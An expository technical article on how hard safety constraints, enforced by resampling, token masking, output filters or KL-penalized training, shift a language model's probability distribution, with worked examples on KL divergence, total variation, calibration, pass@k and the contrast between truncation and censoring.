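# What hard safety constraints do to the rest of a model's behavior

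## Models as probability distributions, and ways to forbid outputs

A hard safety constraint on an AI model is a rule that certain outputs must never appear, such as a synthesis route for a nerve agent or a command that deletes a customer's database. Developers enforce such rules by training the model, blocking words during generation, or checking the finished text. A language model is a probability distribution over texts, and probabilities add up to one, so whatever probability the forbidden texts had must go to other texts. It may go to a refusal, a harmless answer, or something nobody intended. Researchers have used proofs and experiments to study how this affects a model's accuracy, confidence, and behavior on unrelated requests.

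### From tokens to a distribution over texts

A language model works with tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws an end marker. A model that works this way is called *autoregressive*.

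The probability of a complete output y = (y₁, …, yₙ) for a prompt x is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(end | x, y₁ … yₙ)

If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 as the first token of an answer, and then gives the end marker 0.8, the one-word answer "Paris" has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings. However, *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) shows that if the end marker becomes unlikely fast enough, some probability goes to texts that never end.

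Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero because, as *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) explains, the exponential function never equals zero. A token whose score is 30 below the best one still gets about a ten-trillionth of the best one's probability. So every finite text has some chance of appearing, including texts that no training corpus could contain. Vieira and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Its tokenizer always encodes "the" as a single token, so the word never appears in training as "t" followed by "he", but the model still gives that sequence of tokens a nonzero probability.

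Token probabilities of exactly zero usually come from the sampling software. Many services sample only from the k most likely tokens. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* that the Qwen models have 151,643 tokens and a recommended k of 20. Ordinary sampling therefore already forbids nearly the whole vocabulary at each step, for reasons unrelated to safety.

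### Hard constraints, penalties and limits on averages

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet et al., 2024) defines a hard constraint as a function b that takes a complete output y and returns 1 if it is allowed or 0 if it is forbidden. A model p satisfies the constraint if every output y with p(y) > 0 has b(y) = 1. The outputs with b(y) = 1 form the *allowed set*. The *base model* is the model before the constraint is imposed, and the *excluded mass* is the total probability it gives to forbidden outputs.

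This definition doesn't limit how the model distributes probability among the allowed outputs. As Kim and colleagues point out, a model that repeats one permitted sentence forever satisfies it. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes a practical case where such a model would be useless. Engineers who use a model to write test files for the SQLite database engine need valid files that exercise as many different paths through the program as possible. The usual second requirement is therefore that the constrained model stay as close as possible to the base model. The natural target is the *conditioned model*, which is the base model restricted to the allowed set, with its probabilities rescaled to sum to one.

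A parser can compute b correctly every time for "valid JSON" (JSON is a strict text format in which programs exchange data). There is no parser for "harmful", so b has to come from a human or automated judge, which makes mistakes. Results about formats therefore apply to safety only as far as the judge can be trusted.

A penalty is weaker than a ban because it makes bad outputs rarer without ruling them out. Training lowers the score of bad outputs and, in the common setup, also discourages the model from moving away from the base model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the best possible result of such training: each option keeps its base probability times exp(V/τ), rescaled, where V is the option's reward and τ is the weight on staying close to the base model. For any finite penalty, that factor is above zero. Suppose the base model gives a forbidden reply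 2% of the time, the penalty is 5τ, and all other replies have a reward of zero. The forbidden reply's probability falls to about 0.014%, or one in 7,300. At a million such prompts a day, the model would still give nearly 140 forbidden replies.

Other methods, such as Safe RLHF, limit average harm. Safe RLHF is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of replies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it as learning one score for helpfulness and another for harm, then maximizing helpfulness while keeping the expected harm score below a threshold. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses two prompts to show how a model can meet this limit and still give an unsafe reply. In the example, any harm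 score above zero counts as unsafe. The reply to one prompt scores −10 and the reply to the other scores +5, so the average is −2.5 and the model passes, although the second reply is unsafe.

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) puts constraints on every output and constraints on the overall distribution into one framework. Its example is a model whose outputs must all be about sports, with half of them mentioning a female character. Both requirements set the average of a yes-or-no feature across outputs. Requiring an average of 1.0 for sports allows no exceptions, so it amounts to a hard constraint, while requiring 0.5 for female characters doesn't constrain any single output.

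### Where a constraint can act

The most direct method is to resample. The software draws a complete output, checks it, and draws again if it fails. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), developers who needed valid JSON did this for years by retrying their requests. The accepted outputs follow the conditioned model exactly, but resampling can be slow. Vieira and colleagues give the expected running time as proportional to one over the allowed probability, so a rule that one output in a thousand satisfies needs about a thousand draws.

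*Token masking* avoids the waste by setting the probabilities of forbidden next tokens to zero at each step and rescaling the others. In OpenAI's product, the developer supplies a schema, a description of the fields the output must have, and after every token the software works out which tokens the schema allows next. For example, it allows an opening brace at the start of an object but not in the middle of a field's name. But masking one token at a time generally gives a different distribution from resampling. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) makes the broader point that constrained generation in practical systems usually only approximates exact conditioning.

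Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, which documents the same feature in the Claude models, lists three exceptions to the guarantee. A refusal on safety grounds takes precedence over the schema, a reply that reaches its length limit may be cut off, and a value may differ from the permitted one in capitalization.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, changes the model itself. Kim and colleagues consider the rule "never write the token *bad*". One could sample many texts from the base model, delete those that contain the token, and fine-tune on the rest. The new model would write "bad" less often, but softmax would still give the token some probability. Training alone also fell short in an OpenAI product, where a model trained to follow complicated schemas scored 93% on the company's own benchmark. Adding masking raised the score to 100%.

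A developer can also restrict the weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. For example, a lender using a simple scoring formula can forbid a negative weight on income so that a credit score never falls when income rises. In a Bayesian treatment, which puts a probability distribution over possible weights, this restriction removes the settings with a negative income weight and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The approach carries over less directly to a large language model, because no simple condition on billions of weights corresponds to "never explain how to build a bomb". And if the model ends in a softmax, any finite weights give every text a nonzero probability, so restricting them can push the probability of a forbidden text below some bound but not to zero.

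Finally, an outside filter leaves the model alone. A bank might run a second program that reads each draft from its chatbot and, on finding something that looks like a card number, sends a fixed refusal instead. Resampling shares the excluded mass among all allowed outputs, whereas the filter gives all of it to the refusal. Take an invented prompt with three possible replies:

| Reply | Base model | After resampling | After a filter |
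|---|---|---|---|
| Useful answer | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Forbidden answer | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods enforce the same rule perfectly, but users get a refusal one-third of the time with one method and two-fifths of the time with the other.

### Measuring how far the distribution has moved

The most common measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

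KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

It is zero when p and q are identical, and it is measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2. Its value depends on the order of p and q. With the filtered model first and the base model second, the table gives 0.17 bits (0.15 for resampling). With the base model first, the forbidden answer contributes 0.10 · log(0.10/0), which makes the total infinite.

In training, *forward* KL divergence takes the target distribution first and *reverse* KL takes the trained model first, though authors do not use the labels consistently. Suppose the target splits probability evenly between two good answers, and the trained model gives one of them 99.9%. The forward divergence is about 4 bits and grows without limit as the other answer's probability approaches zero. The reverse divergence stays just under 1 bit. This is why, as *TMPO* (2026) explains for image-generating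 models, training on forward KL forces a model to cover the whole target, while training on reverse KL allows it to cover only part.

*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities, and it always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.10 for both methods in the table because it measures how much probability moved but not where it went. Price and colleagues explain that at a distance of 0.01, samples from the two distributions can be paired so that they are identical 99% of the time. They also favor it for comparing systems when one censors swear words, because the KL divergence can then be infinite. KL remains the default mostly for convenience, since the divergence over a whole text is a sum of expected per-token terms and total variation has no such rule.

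But small differences per token add up. Price and colleagues ran a small Qwen model with identical weights on two standard inference engines, the programs that serve models to users, and estimated a distance of 0.586 over 500 tokens. Given one such text, an ideal detector could identify the engine that produced it about 79% of the time. Rescoring the same texts with a different batch size lowered the estimate to 0.363. A large distance between a model's outputs before and after a constraint therefore means little unless we know how much of it comes from the serving software.

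### Calibration, capability and everything else

Three outcomes matter once a constraint is in place. The first is *calibration*, or how closely a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 70% of them. For a language model, the probability may be a number it states in words or the one it implicitly gives to its answer.

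The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine classifications of animal pictures with bins of width 0.2:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
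|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

The weighted average is 0.104, where 0 is perfect. With ten bins instead of five, the same nine predictions give 0.18 or 0.24, depending on which bin a prediction of exactly 0.70 falls into. Larger samples reduce this sensitivity to binning, but *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) still treats it as serious enough to choose the bins by a special procedure. A low error also doesn't imply skill. Pavlovic notes that a classifier scores a perfect 0 if it always answers "cat" with 70% confidence on a set where 70% of the pictures are cats.

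The second outcome is capability, which takes two numbers to measure. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt at a problem succeeds. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for a problem with success rate p. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes pass@1 as reliability and pass@k as coverage. To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n ≥ k attempts, count the c successes, and compute the chance that a random k of the n attempts include at least one success. This chance is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, one success in four attempts gives an estimated pass@2 of 1/2.

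The formula applies to each problem separately, and the results are then averaged. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) reports a base model with a pass@1 of 18.4% and a pass@64 of 80.4%. If every problem were equally hard, 64 attempts would solve practically all of them, so the average hides a group of problems that the model almost never solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) cautions that pass@1 and coverage at high k can move in opposite directions after training, when a model concentrates probability on its most common solutions and loses the rare ones. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) notes that for very large k, the measure only counts the problems that the model has any nonzero chance of solving. Softmax alone never reduces that chance to zero, but a hard constraint that forbids every correct answer to a problem does.

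The third outcome is the model's behavior on topics the constraint does not mention. A model forbidden to discuss nerve agents might start to refuse questions about garden pesticides, or give shorter answers about chemistry in general. Researchers have no single standard measure for this. They compare refusal rates on harmless requests, or measure the distance between the old and new distributions on unrelated prompts.

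The evidence on these outcomes is very uneven. Proofs give exact answers, but for idealized versions of the model and the constraint. Decoding experiments run the same weights with and without a mask, which isolates the constraint's effect well, but most of them concern grammars and formats, where it is easy to check whether an output complies. Fine-tuning experiments let researchers follow where the lost probability goes, typically in models small enough to measure closely. Comparisons of models before and after safety training come closest to the question about safety, but such training changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused which effect. Deployed products show what users actually encounter, but outsiders can seldom separate the effects of the several layers of training and filtering.

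## What exact conditioning preserves and what it changes

The easiest constraint to analyze is one that the software enforces by resampling, or redrawing until an output passes. With p(y) as the base model's probability for output y and b(y) as the yes-or-no rule (1 for allowed, 0 for forbidden), the allowed mass for one prompt is

Z = Σ p(y) b(y)

and the excluded mass is 1 − Z. For an allowed output y to come back on the kth draw, the first k − 1 draws must all fail, which has probability (1 − Z)ᵏ⁻¹, and the kth draw must be y. Summing over all k gives p(y) · (1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …) = p(y)/Z. Resampling therefore produces the conditioned model

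g(y) = p(y) b(y) / Z

Every allowed output becomes more likely by the same factor, 1/Z. This factor is about 1.01 if the rule excludes 1% of the base model's probability, and far larger if the rule excludes nearly all of it. Kim and colleagues required 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to contain the string "amazing". Only about 0.23% of the base model's texts did, so conditioning made each of those texts about 435 times as likely.

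### Ratios and the closest allowed model

Because the factor 1/Z is the same for all allowed outputs, it cancels when we compare two of them:

g(y′) / g(y) = p(y′) / p(y)

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences, one saying that people first cultivated potatoes in South America and the other saying Africa. If the rule allows both and the base model makes the South America sentence 100 times as likely as the Africa one, so does the conditioned model. They conclude that conditioning doesn't distort the model's knowledge or reasoning on allowed outputs. That is right for any pair of allowed outputs, though conditioning preserves the base model's mistakes just as exactly. No other model that produces only allowed outputs has this property, because keeping all the ratios means multiplying every allowed probability by the same constant, and only 1/Z makes them sum to one.

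The ratios hold between complete outputs but not between groups of outputs, such as all texts with the same opening or on the same topic. A group's new probability is its old one, times the fraction of the group that the rule allows, divided by Z. Kim and colleagues give the example of a ban on the word "malaria", which must also make openings about the risks of mosquitoes less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of texts begin with such an opening, half of those go on to mention malaria, and no other text does. The excluded mass is 1%, and the share of texts with a mosquito opening falls from 2% to about 1%.

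The conditioned model is also the fully allowed model closest to the base model in KL divergence. Let q be any model that gives probability only to allowed outputs. Wherever q(y) is above zero, p(y) = Z · g(y), so

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / (Z · g(y)) ) = KL(q‖g) + log(1/Z)

The last term is the same for every q, and KL(q‖g) is zero only when q equals g. The minimum is therefore −log Z, and only the conditioned model reaches it. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, studied this kind of problem for convex sets of distributions in general and called the closest member the *I-projection*. The equation above resembles Pythagoras' theorem, with KL in place of squared distance, because KL(q‖p) is the sum of KL(q‖g) and KL(g‖p).

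Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which the base model assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25 to five possible outputs, the last two of which are invalid. The valid outputs have a total probability of 0.50, so conditioning doubles their probabilities to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The table compares this with other ways to satisfy the same rule. KL is in bits, with the constrained model as the first argument.

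| | Base | Conditioned | Equal shares | All lost mass to output 2 | Output 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Output 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KL from base | 0 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.23 | 3.32 |
| Total variation from base | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

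All four constrained models comply perfectly, so, as Dymetman points out, training that rewards only compliance does not favor any one of them over the others. Adding a KL penalty is one way to favor the conditioned model, although an ordinary network may not be able to represent it exactly.

### How much behavior can change on one prompt

The total variation distance between the base model and the conditioned model is exactly the excluded mass, 1 − Z. Conditioning removes that much probability from forbidden outputs and adds the same amount to allowed ones, and total variation is half the sum of these losses and gains. No model that produces only allowed outputs can be closer to the base model by this measure, because each has to move at least that much probability. But several can be equally close, as the table shows.

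*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) proves a similar bound for a constraint against copying. Its method draws an output and rejects it if the model assigns it a much higher probability than models trained without the copyrighted work do. On each prompt, the total variation distance between the resulting model and the original is at most the probability of rejection. As the paper explains, a developer whose model recites copyrighted text 1% of the time may well accept a 1% loss in quality to avoid the lawsuits that copying could bring.

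The excluded mass also limits how far averages can move. Let f(y) be any quantity between 0 and 1, such as whether an answer is correct. The base model's average of f is a mixture of its average on allowed outputs, with weight Z, and its average on forbidden outputs, with weight 1 − Z. Rearranging gives

(new average) − (old average) = (1 − Z) · (average on allowed outputs − average on forbidden outputs)

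The second bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the average can't move by more than 1 − Z. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and a rule excludes 2% of its outputs, its accuracy can change by at most two percentage points. Accuracy rises to 80.6% if the forbidden outputs were correct half the time, and stays at 80% if they were correct as often as the others. In general, conditioning changes an unrelated behavior on a given prompt only to the extent that the behavior was more or less common among the forbidden outputs than among the allowed ones.

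This bound is in percentage points, so it constrains rare behaviors only loosely. A rule that excludes 1% of replies can eliminate a behavior that appears in 1% of them. Increases are more tightly limited. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) covers a family of divergences that includes KL and the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two distributions. When one distribution is the other conditioned on an event, every divergence of positive order in the family equals minus the log of the event's probability. So no output or group of outputs can become more than 1/Z times as likely. If the rule excludes 2% of the probability mass, a bad reply that it does not exclude can rise from one in a million to at most 1.02 in a million.

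These exact results are much tighter than the standard general bound. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence (with natural logarithms). When the excluded mass is 1%, that bound is 7%, seven times the true distance.

### Why an average over prompts misleads

These bounds apply to one prompt at a time, but developers are more likely to know an average, such as the share of all replies that a filter rejects. Suppose a safety rule excludes nothing on 990 out of 1,000 prompts and 90% of the probability on each of the other ten. The average excluded mass is only 0.9%, but on those ten prompts every surviving reply becomes ten times as likely, the KL divergence is 3.3 bits, and accuracy could change by up to 90 percentage points.

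A formatting rule that removes 0.9% of the probability on every prompt has the same average, but it multiplies the surviving probabilities by only 1.009. The average KL divergence separates the two cases a little, at 0.033 bits for the safety rule and 0.013 bits for the formatting rule. A toxicologist whose honest question is among the ten couldn't tell from either average how much the replies have changed. Safety rules are probably closer to the case where the removed probability is concentrated on a few prompts, because most of the forbidden text about nerve agents comes in response to requests about nerve agents. For such rules, the distribution of the removed probability across prompts matters more than its average.

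Small effects can also accumulate over many prompts. If a rule excludes 1% of the base model's probability on each of 100 prompts and the replies are independent, the total variation distance for the whole set of replies is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, which is the chance that the base model would have given at least one forbidden reply. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) raises a related objection to the copyright guarantee, which limits copying on a single prompt but does not cover someone who uses many prompts.

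### New dependence between features

Conditioning can make independent features of a reply dependent. For example, half of a model's replies to a chemistry question might name a specific chemical and half might give quantities, with the two features independent. Each of the four combinations then has probability 1/4. If a rule forbids replies that do both, perhaps because they amount to a recipe, the other three combinations rise to 1/3 each.

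The rule allows each feature on its own, but the probability of each has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. The features are also no longer independent, and their correlation has gone from 0 to −0.5. A reply that names a chemical never gives quantities, while a reply that doesn't name one still gives quantities half the time. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox, and it often appears when a study includes only people who passed some selection.

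*Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026) includes an identity for the KL divergence from conditioning. When two features start out independent, the divergence is the sum of the shift in each feature and the dependence that conditioning creates between them. In the chemistry example, the total is log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits, with 0.163 bits from the two shifts and 0.252 from the dependence. None of these terms can be negative, so the new dependence is never more than the total, −log Z, which is about 0.014 bits for a rule that excludes 1% of the probability.

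Some features don't change. If the base model's choice between British and American spelling is independent of whether a reply is allowed, the conditioned model uses each exactly as often as before. Likewise, if the ban covered only naming chemicals, quantities would still appear half the time in this example. Features are seldom this independent in real language models, because the topic of a reply affects its vocabulary, length, tone and much else.

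### Cutting off one end of a scale

Many safety rules rely on a judge that scores how dangerous or detailed a reply is, and they forbid every reply that scores above a cutoff. If the scores follow a normal distribution, we can calculate how the cutoff affects the replies that are still allowed.

Measure scores in standard deviations from the mean, and let φ be the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(c) the share of scores below a cutoff c. After removing everything above c,

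mean = −φ(c) / Φ(c)

variance = 1 − c · φ(c) / Φ(c) − ( φ(c) / Φ(c) )²

The integral of xφ(x) up to c is −φ(c), which gives the formula for the mean. Integration by parts gives the average squared score, 1 − c · φ(c)/Φ(c), and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance.

Removing the top 5% means setting c = 1.645, where φ(c) = 0.103 and Φ(c) = 0.95. The mean falls by 0.11 standard deviations, and the variance falls by 19%. Both changes are larger than 5%, which doesn't contradict the earlier bound because these scores have no upper or lower limit. The removed replies had a mean score of 2.06, far from average, so they contributed a lot to the spread. If the score measures technical detail, the model's replies become slightly less detailed on average and noticeably more uniform.

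When the rule forbids nearly every reply to a prompt, a much larger share of the surviving replies score close to the cutoff. If only the lowest-scoring 5% of replies pass, about 19% of those survivors are within 0.1 standard deviations of the cutoff, compared with 1.2% when the rule removes only the top 5%. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in research on vision models, where researchers study an internal feature by collecting images that activate it above some threshold. In an experiment with synthetic data, raising the cutoff until the survivors' average score went from 5 to 7 increased the share within 0.05 of the cutoff from 1.0% to 1.9%. The paper argues that such samples are brittle, since a small change in the threshold can replace many of them.

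The experiment did not involve safety, but the same arithmetic applies to a harm score. On the most dangerous prompts, the allowed replies tend to be ones that barely passed, and small errors by the judge matter most for those replies.

### Confidence after removing an option

Conditioning on an event is the correct way to update beliefs after learning that the event is true. A safety rule applies the same formula without any new evidence about the world, and this can damage calibration.

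A model might give the three options in a multiple-choice question probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The model is well calibrated, so over 1,000 questions like this, the first option is correct 400 times and each of the others 300 times. A rule then masks the third option, perhaps because it names a dangerous compound. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 raises the first option to 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 and the second to 0.43.

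The model's top answer is unchanged and still correct on 400 of the 1,000 questions, but its confidence in that answer has risen from 40% to 57%. That confidence matches its accuracy on the 700 questions where the masked option is false, since the top answer is correct on 400 of them. Across all 1,000 questions, the model is overconfident by 17 percentage points. On the 300 questions where the masked option is true, it gives the correct answer a probability of zero.

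Whether rescaled probabilities remain calibrated depends on why the rule forbids an output. If a proof checker rejects a proof, the rejection is evidence that the proof is wrong, so it makes sense to move its probability to the remaining candidates. But a rule against dangerous information may forbid answers because they are true and useful. Good calibration under a correctness constraint therefore doesn't show that a model will be well calibrated under a safety constraint.

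### Spreading the lost probability or refusing

A filter that replaces every forbidden output with a fixed refusal avoids this particular problem. In the multiple-choice example, it leaves the first two options at 0.4 and 0.3 and gives the remaining 0.3 to "I can't answer that." The model can still report 40% confidence in the first option and be right 40% of the time. Among the replies that choose an option, 57% choose the first one, but that doesn't mean the first option is correct 57% of the time.

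Statisticians draw a similar distinction between truncated and censored data. A truncated dataset omits values beyond a limit, while a censored one records only that they reached it. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms produces censored data, because a heavier person still gets a reading of 150. Resampling corresponds to truncation, and a filter that refuses corresponds to censoring, because the refusal shows that an output was withheld.

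When the top 5% of a standard normal distribution is recorded at the cutoff c, the mean is c · (1 − Φ(c)) − φ(c), or −0.02, and the variance falls by 8.5%. Truncation lowered the mean by 0.11 and the variance by 19%. Censoring changes both less because it moves the affected values only as far as the cutoff. A refusal usually isn't close to the reply it replaces, though. If the scale measures technical detail and a refusal scores −3, replacing the top 5% with refusals lowers the mean by 0.25 standard deviations, more than twice as much as truncation.

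Resampling raises the probabilities of all allowed outputs but keeps the ratios between them. A filter that replaces excluded outputs with a refusal can make the refusal much more likely, but it leaves the probability of every other allowed output unchanged. Suppose the rule excludes 90% of the base model's probability on a prompt, and the base model would have refused 0.1% of the time. The model then refuses 1% of the time with resampling and 90.1% of the time with the filter. Total variation from the base model is 0.90 in both cases, but the KL divergence is 3.3 bits for resampling and 8.8 bits for the filter.

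Resampling is clearly better by the KL measure, but it looks worse if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose 90% of the base model's replies to some prompt are harmful, and the judge catches 99% of those and never rejects a harmless reply. With a filter, the user receives a harmful reply 0.9% of the time. With resampling, each rejection gives the model another chance to produce a harmful reply that the judge misses. The total probability of the allowed replies is Z = 0.10 + 0.009 = 0.109, so the user receives a harmful reply 0.009/0.109 = 8.3% of the time. Dividing by Z preserves the ratios between good answers, but it also makes the harmful replies that the judge misses about nine times as likely.

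A developer can choose something between a filter and exact conditioning by resampling up to a fixed number of times and then refusing. If the allowed mass is 10% and the limit is ten draws, the model refuses 35% of the time. Raising the limit moves the result away from a filter and toward the conditioned model. Whatever the limit, the answers that remain after refusals are discarded follow the conditioned distribution, provided that the base model itself never refuses. An evaluation of a filtered model that leaves out refusals therefore measures the effects of truncation, even though users experience something closer to censoring.

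## Constraints on averages and KL penalties

A filter has to check every reply while the user waits. Training builds a rule into the model in advance, but it usually works with averages, such as the share of replies that break the rule or the average score from a judge. A ban is the special case where the permitted average is zero, so the same mathematics covers both limits on averages and bans, and it shows what happens to the allowed outputs as a limit tightens into a ban.

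### Requirements on averages

*Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) presents a general way to impose such requirements during training. Its running example is a program that learns to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, from sentences that come with few or no correct labels. The programmer knows that every sentence should have a verb and wants the program's labels to reflect this.

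The method needs a feature φ(y), which is a number computed from a labeling y, and a bound b on its average. The constraint set contains every distribution q over labelings that respects the bound:

Q = { q : average of φ(y) under q ≤ b }

If φ is minus the number of verbs and b is −1, then Q contains the distributions that give each sentence at least one verb on average. Training alternates between two steps. The projection step finds the q in Q that minimizes KL(q ‖ p), where p is the model's current distribution over labelings. The fitting step adjusts the model's weights to make the sentences, paired with labelings drawn from q, as probable as possible. No round can lower the training objective, which is the log-likelihood of the data minus the KL divergence between Q and the model.

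The projection has an explicit solution, an exponentially tilted version of p:

q(y) = p(y) exp(−λ φ(y)) / C

Here C makes the probabilities sum to one, and λ is zero if p already meets the bound and otherwise just large enough to meet it. Suppose the model labels no words in a sentence as verbs with probability 50%, one word with probability 40% and two words with probability 10%, for an average of 0.6 verbs. Tilting multiplies the probability of a labeling by e^λ for each verb in it, then rescales by C. At λ = 0.80 the average reaches 1, and the three probabilities become 26.4%, 47.2% and 26.4%. This meets the requirement, but more than a quarter of the labelings still have no verb. A ban on verbless labelings would instead give 0%, 80% and 20%.

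Ganchev and colleagues chose averages because they are easier to compute with. Their program uses only the previous label to pick each label, and a strict rule would require checking at every position whether a verb appears anywhere else in the sentence. The tilted solution avoids this because the exponential of a sum over words splits into one factor per word. The trained model may miss the requirement on new sentences, though usually not by much. Repeating the projection at prediction time fixes that, and it improved results in some of their applications, including matching words between translated sentences. *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs* (Zhu, Chen and Xing, 2012) extends the method to distributions over models.

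### When the permitted average is zero

For a safety rule, let φ(y) be 1 if the output is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed, so that the average of φ is the share of forbidden outputs. With a bound of 0.01, the tilted solution multiplies the probability of every forbidden output by e^(−λ) and rescales, with λ chosen so that forbidden outputs make up 1% of the total. With a bound of zero, every forbidden output must have probability zero, because φ is never negative and so no other output can offset a violation. No finite λ achieves this. The closest distribution in Q is the conditioned model, which the tilted solutions approach as λ grows.

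Khalifa and colleagues, whose example was a model that writes only about sports and mentions a female character half the time, use a formula that covers both kinds of requirement:

q(y) ∝ p(y) · s(y) · exp( λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + … )

The factor s(y) is 0 for outputs that no distribution meeting all the requirements could produce, and 1 for the rest. If every output must satisfy every requirement, the exponential part drops out and the formula gives the conditioned model. The exponential part remains when a requirement concerns the proportion of outputs with some property, and it changes the ratios between the probabilities of allowed outputs.

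Suppose that 10% of the base model's texts are about sports and that one in five of those mentions a female character. Restricting the model to sports makes every sports text ten times as likely, so the share that mentions a female character stays at 20%. To raise that share to 50%, the tilt multiplies the probability of each text that mentions a female character by 2.5 and that of every other sports text by 0.625. Texts within each group keep their relative probabilities, but any text that mentions a female character becomes four times as likely relative to any that doesn't. A proportion requirement therefore changes the relative probabilities of acceptable texts by design, whereas a ban on other topics preserves them.

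### What a KL penalty aims for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually has no explicit bound. Developers choose a reward r(y) and a penalty weight β, and they train the model q to maximize

(average of r under q) − β · KL(q‖p)

where p is the base model for a given prompt. To find the best possible q, define the tilted distribution

p_β(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / C

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(p_β(y)/p(y)) + β log C. Substituting this into the objective cancels p and leaves

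β log C − β · KL(q‖p_β)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is largest, at zero, when q equals p_β. Training with a KL penalty is therefore equivalent to imitating p_β, with reverse KL as the measure of error. The solution has the same form as in posterior regularization, with 1/β in the role of λ. But with a KL penalty the developer sets β and the average follows from it, instead of fixing the average with an explicit bound and solving for λ.

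The formula also has a Bayesian reading, in which the base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood of some evidence, and p_β is the posterior. Suppose the evidence is the statement "this reply is harmless", and a judge gives one reply a 90% chance of being harmless and another 30%. If the reward is the logarithm of that chance and β = 1, two replies that were equally likely under the base model get posterior probabilities of 75% and 25% by Bayes' rule. Halving β squares the likelihoods and gives 90% and 10%, as if a second, independent judge had given the same opinion. If the judge is always certain, each chance is 1 or 0 and the posterior is the conditioned model.

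On this reading, the KL penalty is part of the definition of the target, and training is an approximate form of Bayesian inference. This reading fits when the base model's spread of answers is worth keeping, as in open-ended writing, or when the judge is unreliable and the base model has information that the reward lacks. It is less convincing for a question with one correct answer, because a model that always gives that answer is better than one that keeps the base model's share of wrong ones. A developer who wants variety could also reward it directly.

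### How small the penalty must be

Now let the reward be 1 for an allowed output and 0 for a forbidden one, and let Z be the base model's allowed share. The tilt multiplies every allowed probability by e^(1/β) before rescaling, so the allowed share μ of the tilted distribution satisfies

μ / (1 − μ) = e^(1/β) · Z / (1 − Z)

A KL penalty with weight β multiplies the odds of an allowed output by e^(1/β). If half of the base model's outputs are allowed, the odds start at 1, and raising the allowed share to 0.99 requires odds of 99. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so β must be about 0.22. A target of 0.999 requires a β of about 0.145. Each further tenfold reduction in the share of disallowed outputs adds about 2.3 to 1/β.

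Dymetman points out that the effect of a given β depends on the base share. To reach an allowed share of 0.9, β has to be 0.23 if the base share is 0.1 and 0.45 if it is 0.5. If the base share is already 0.9, no training is needed. He suggests that developers choose the target share and calculate β from it.

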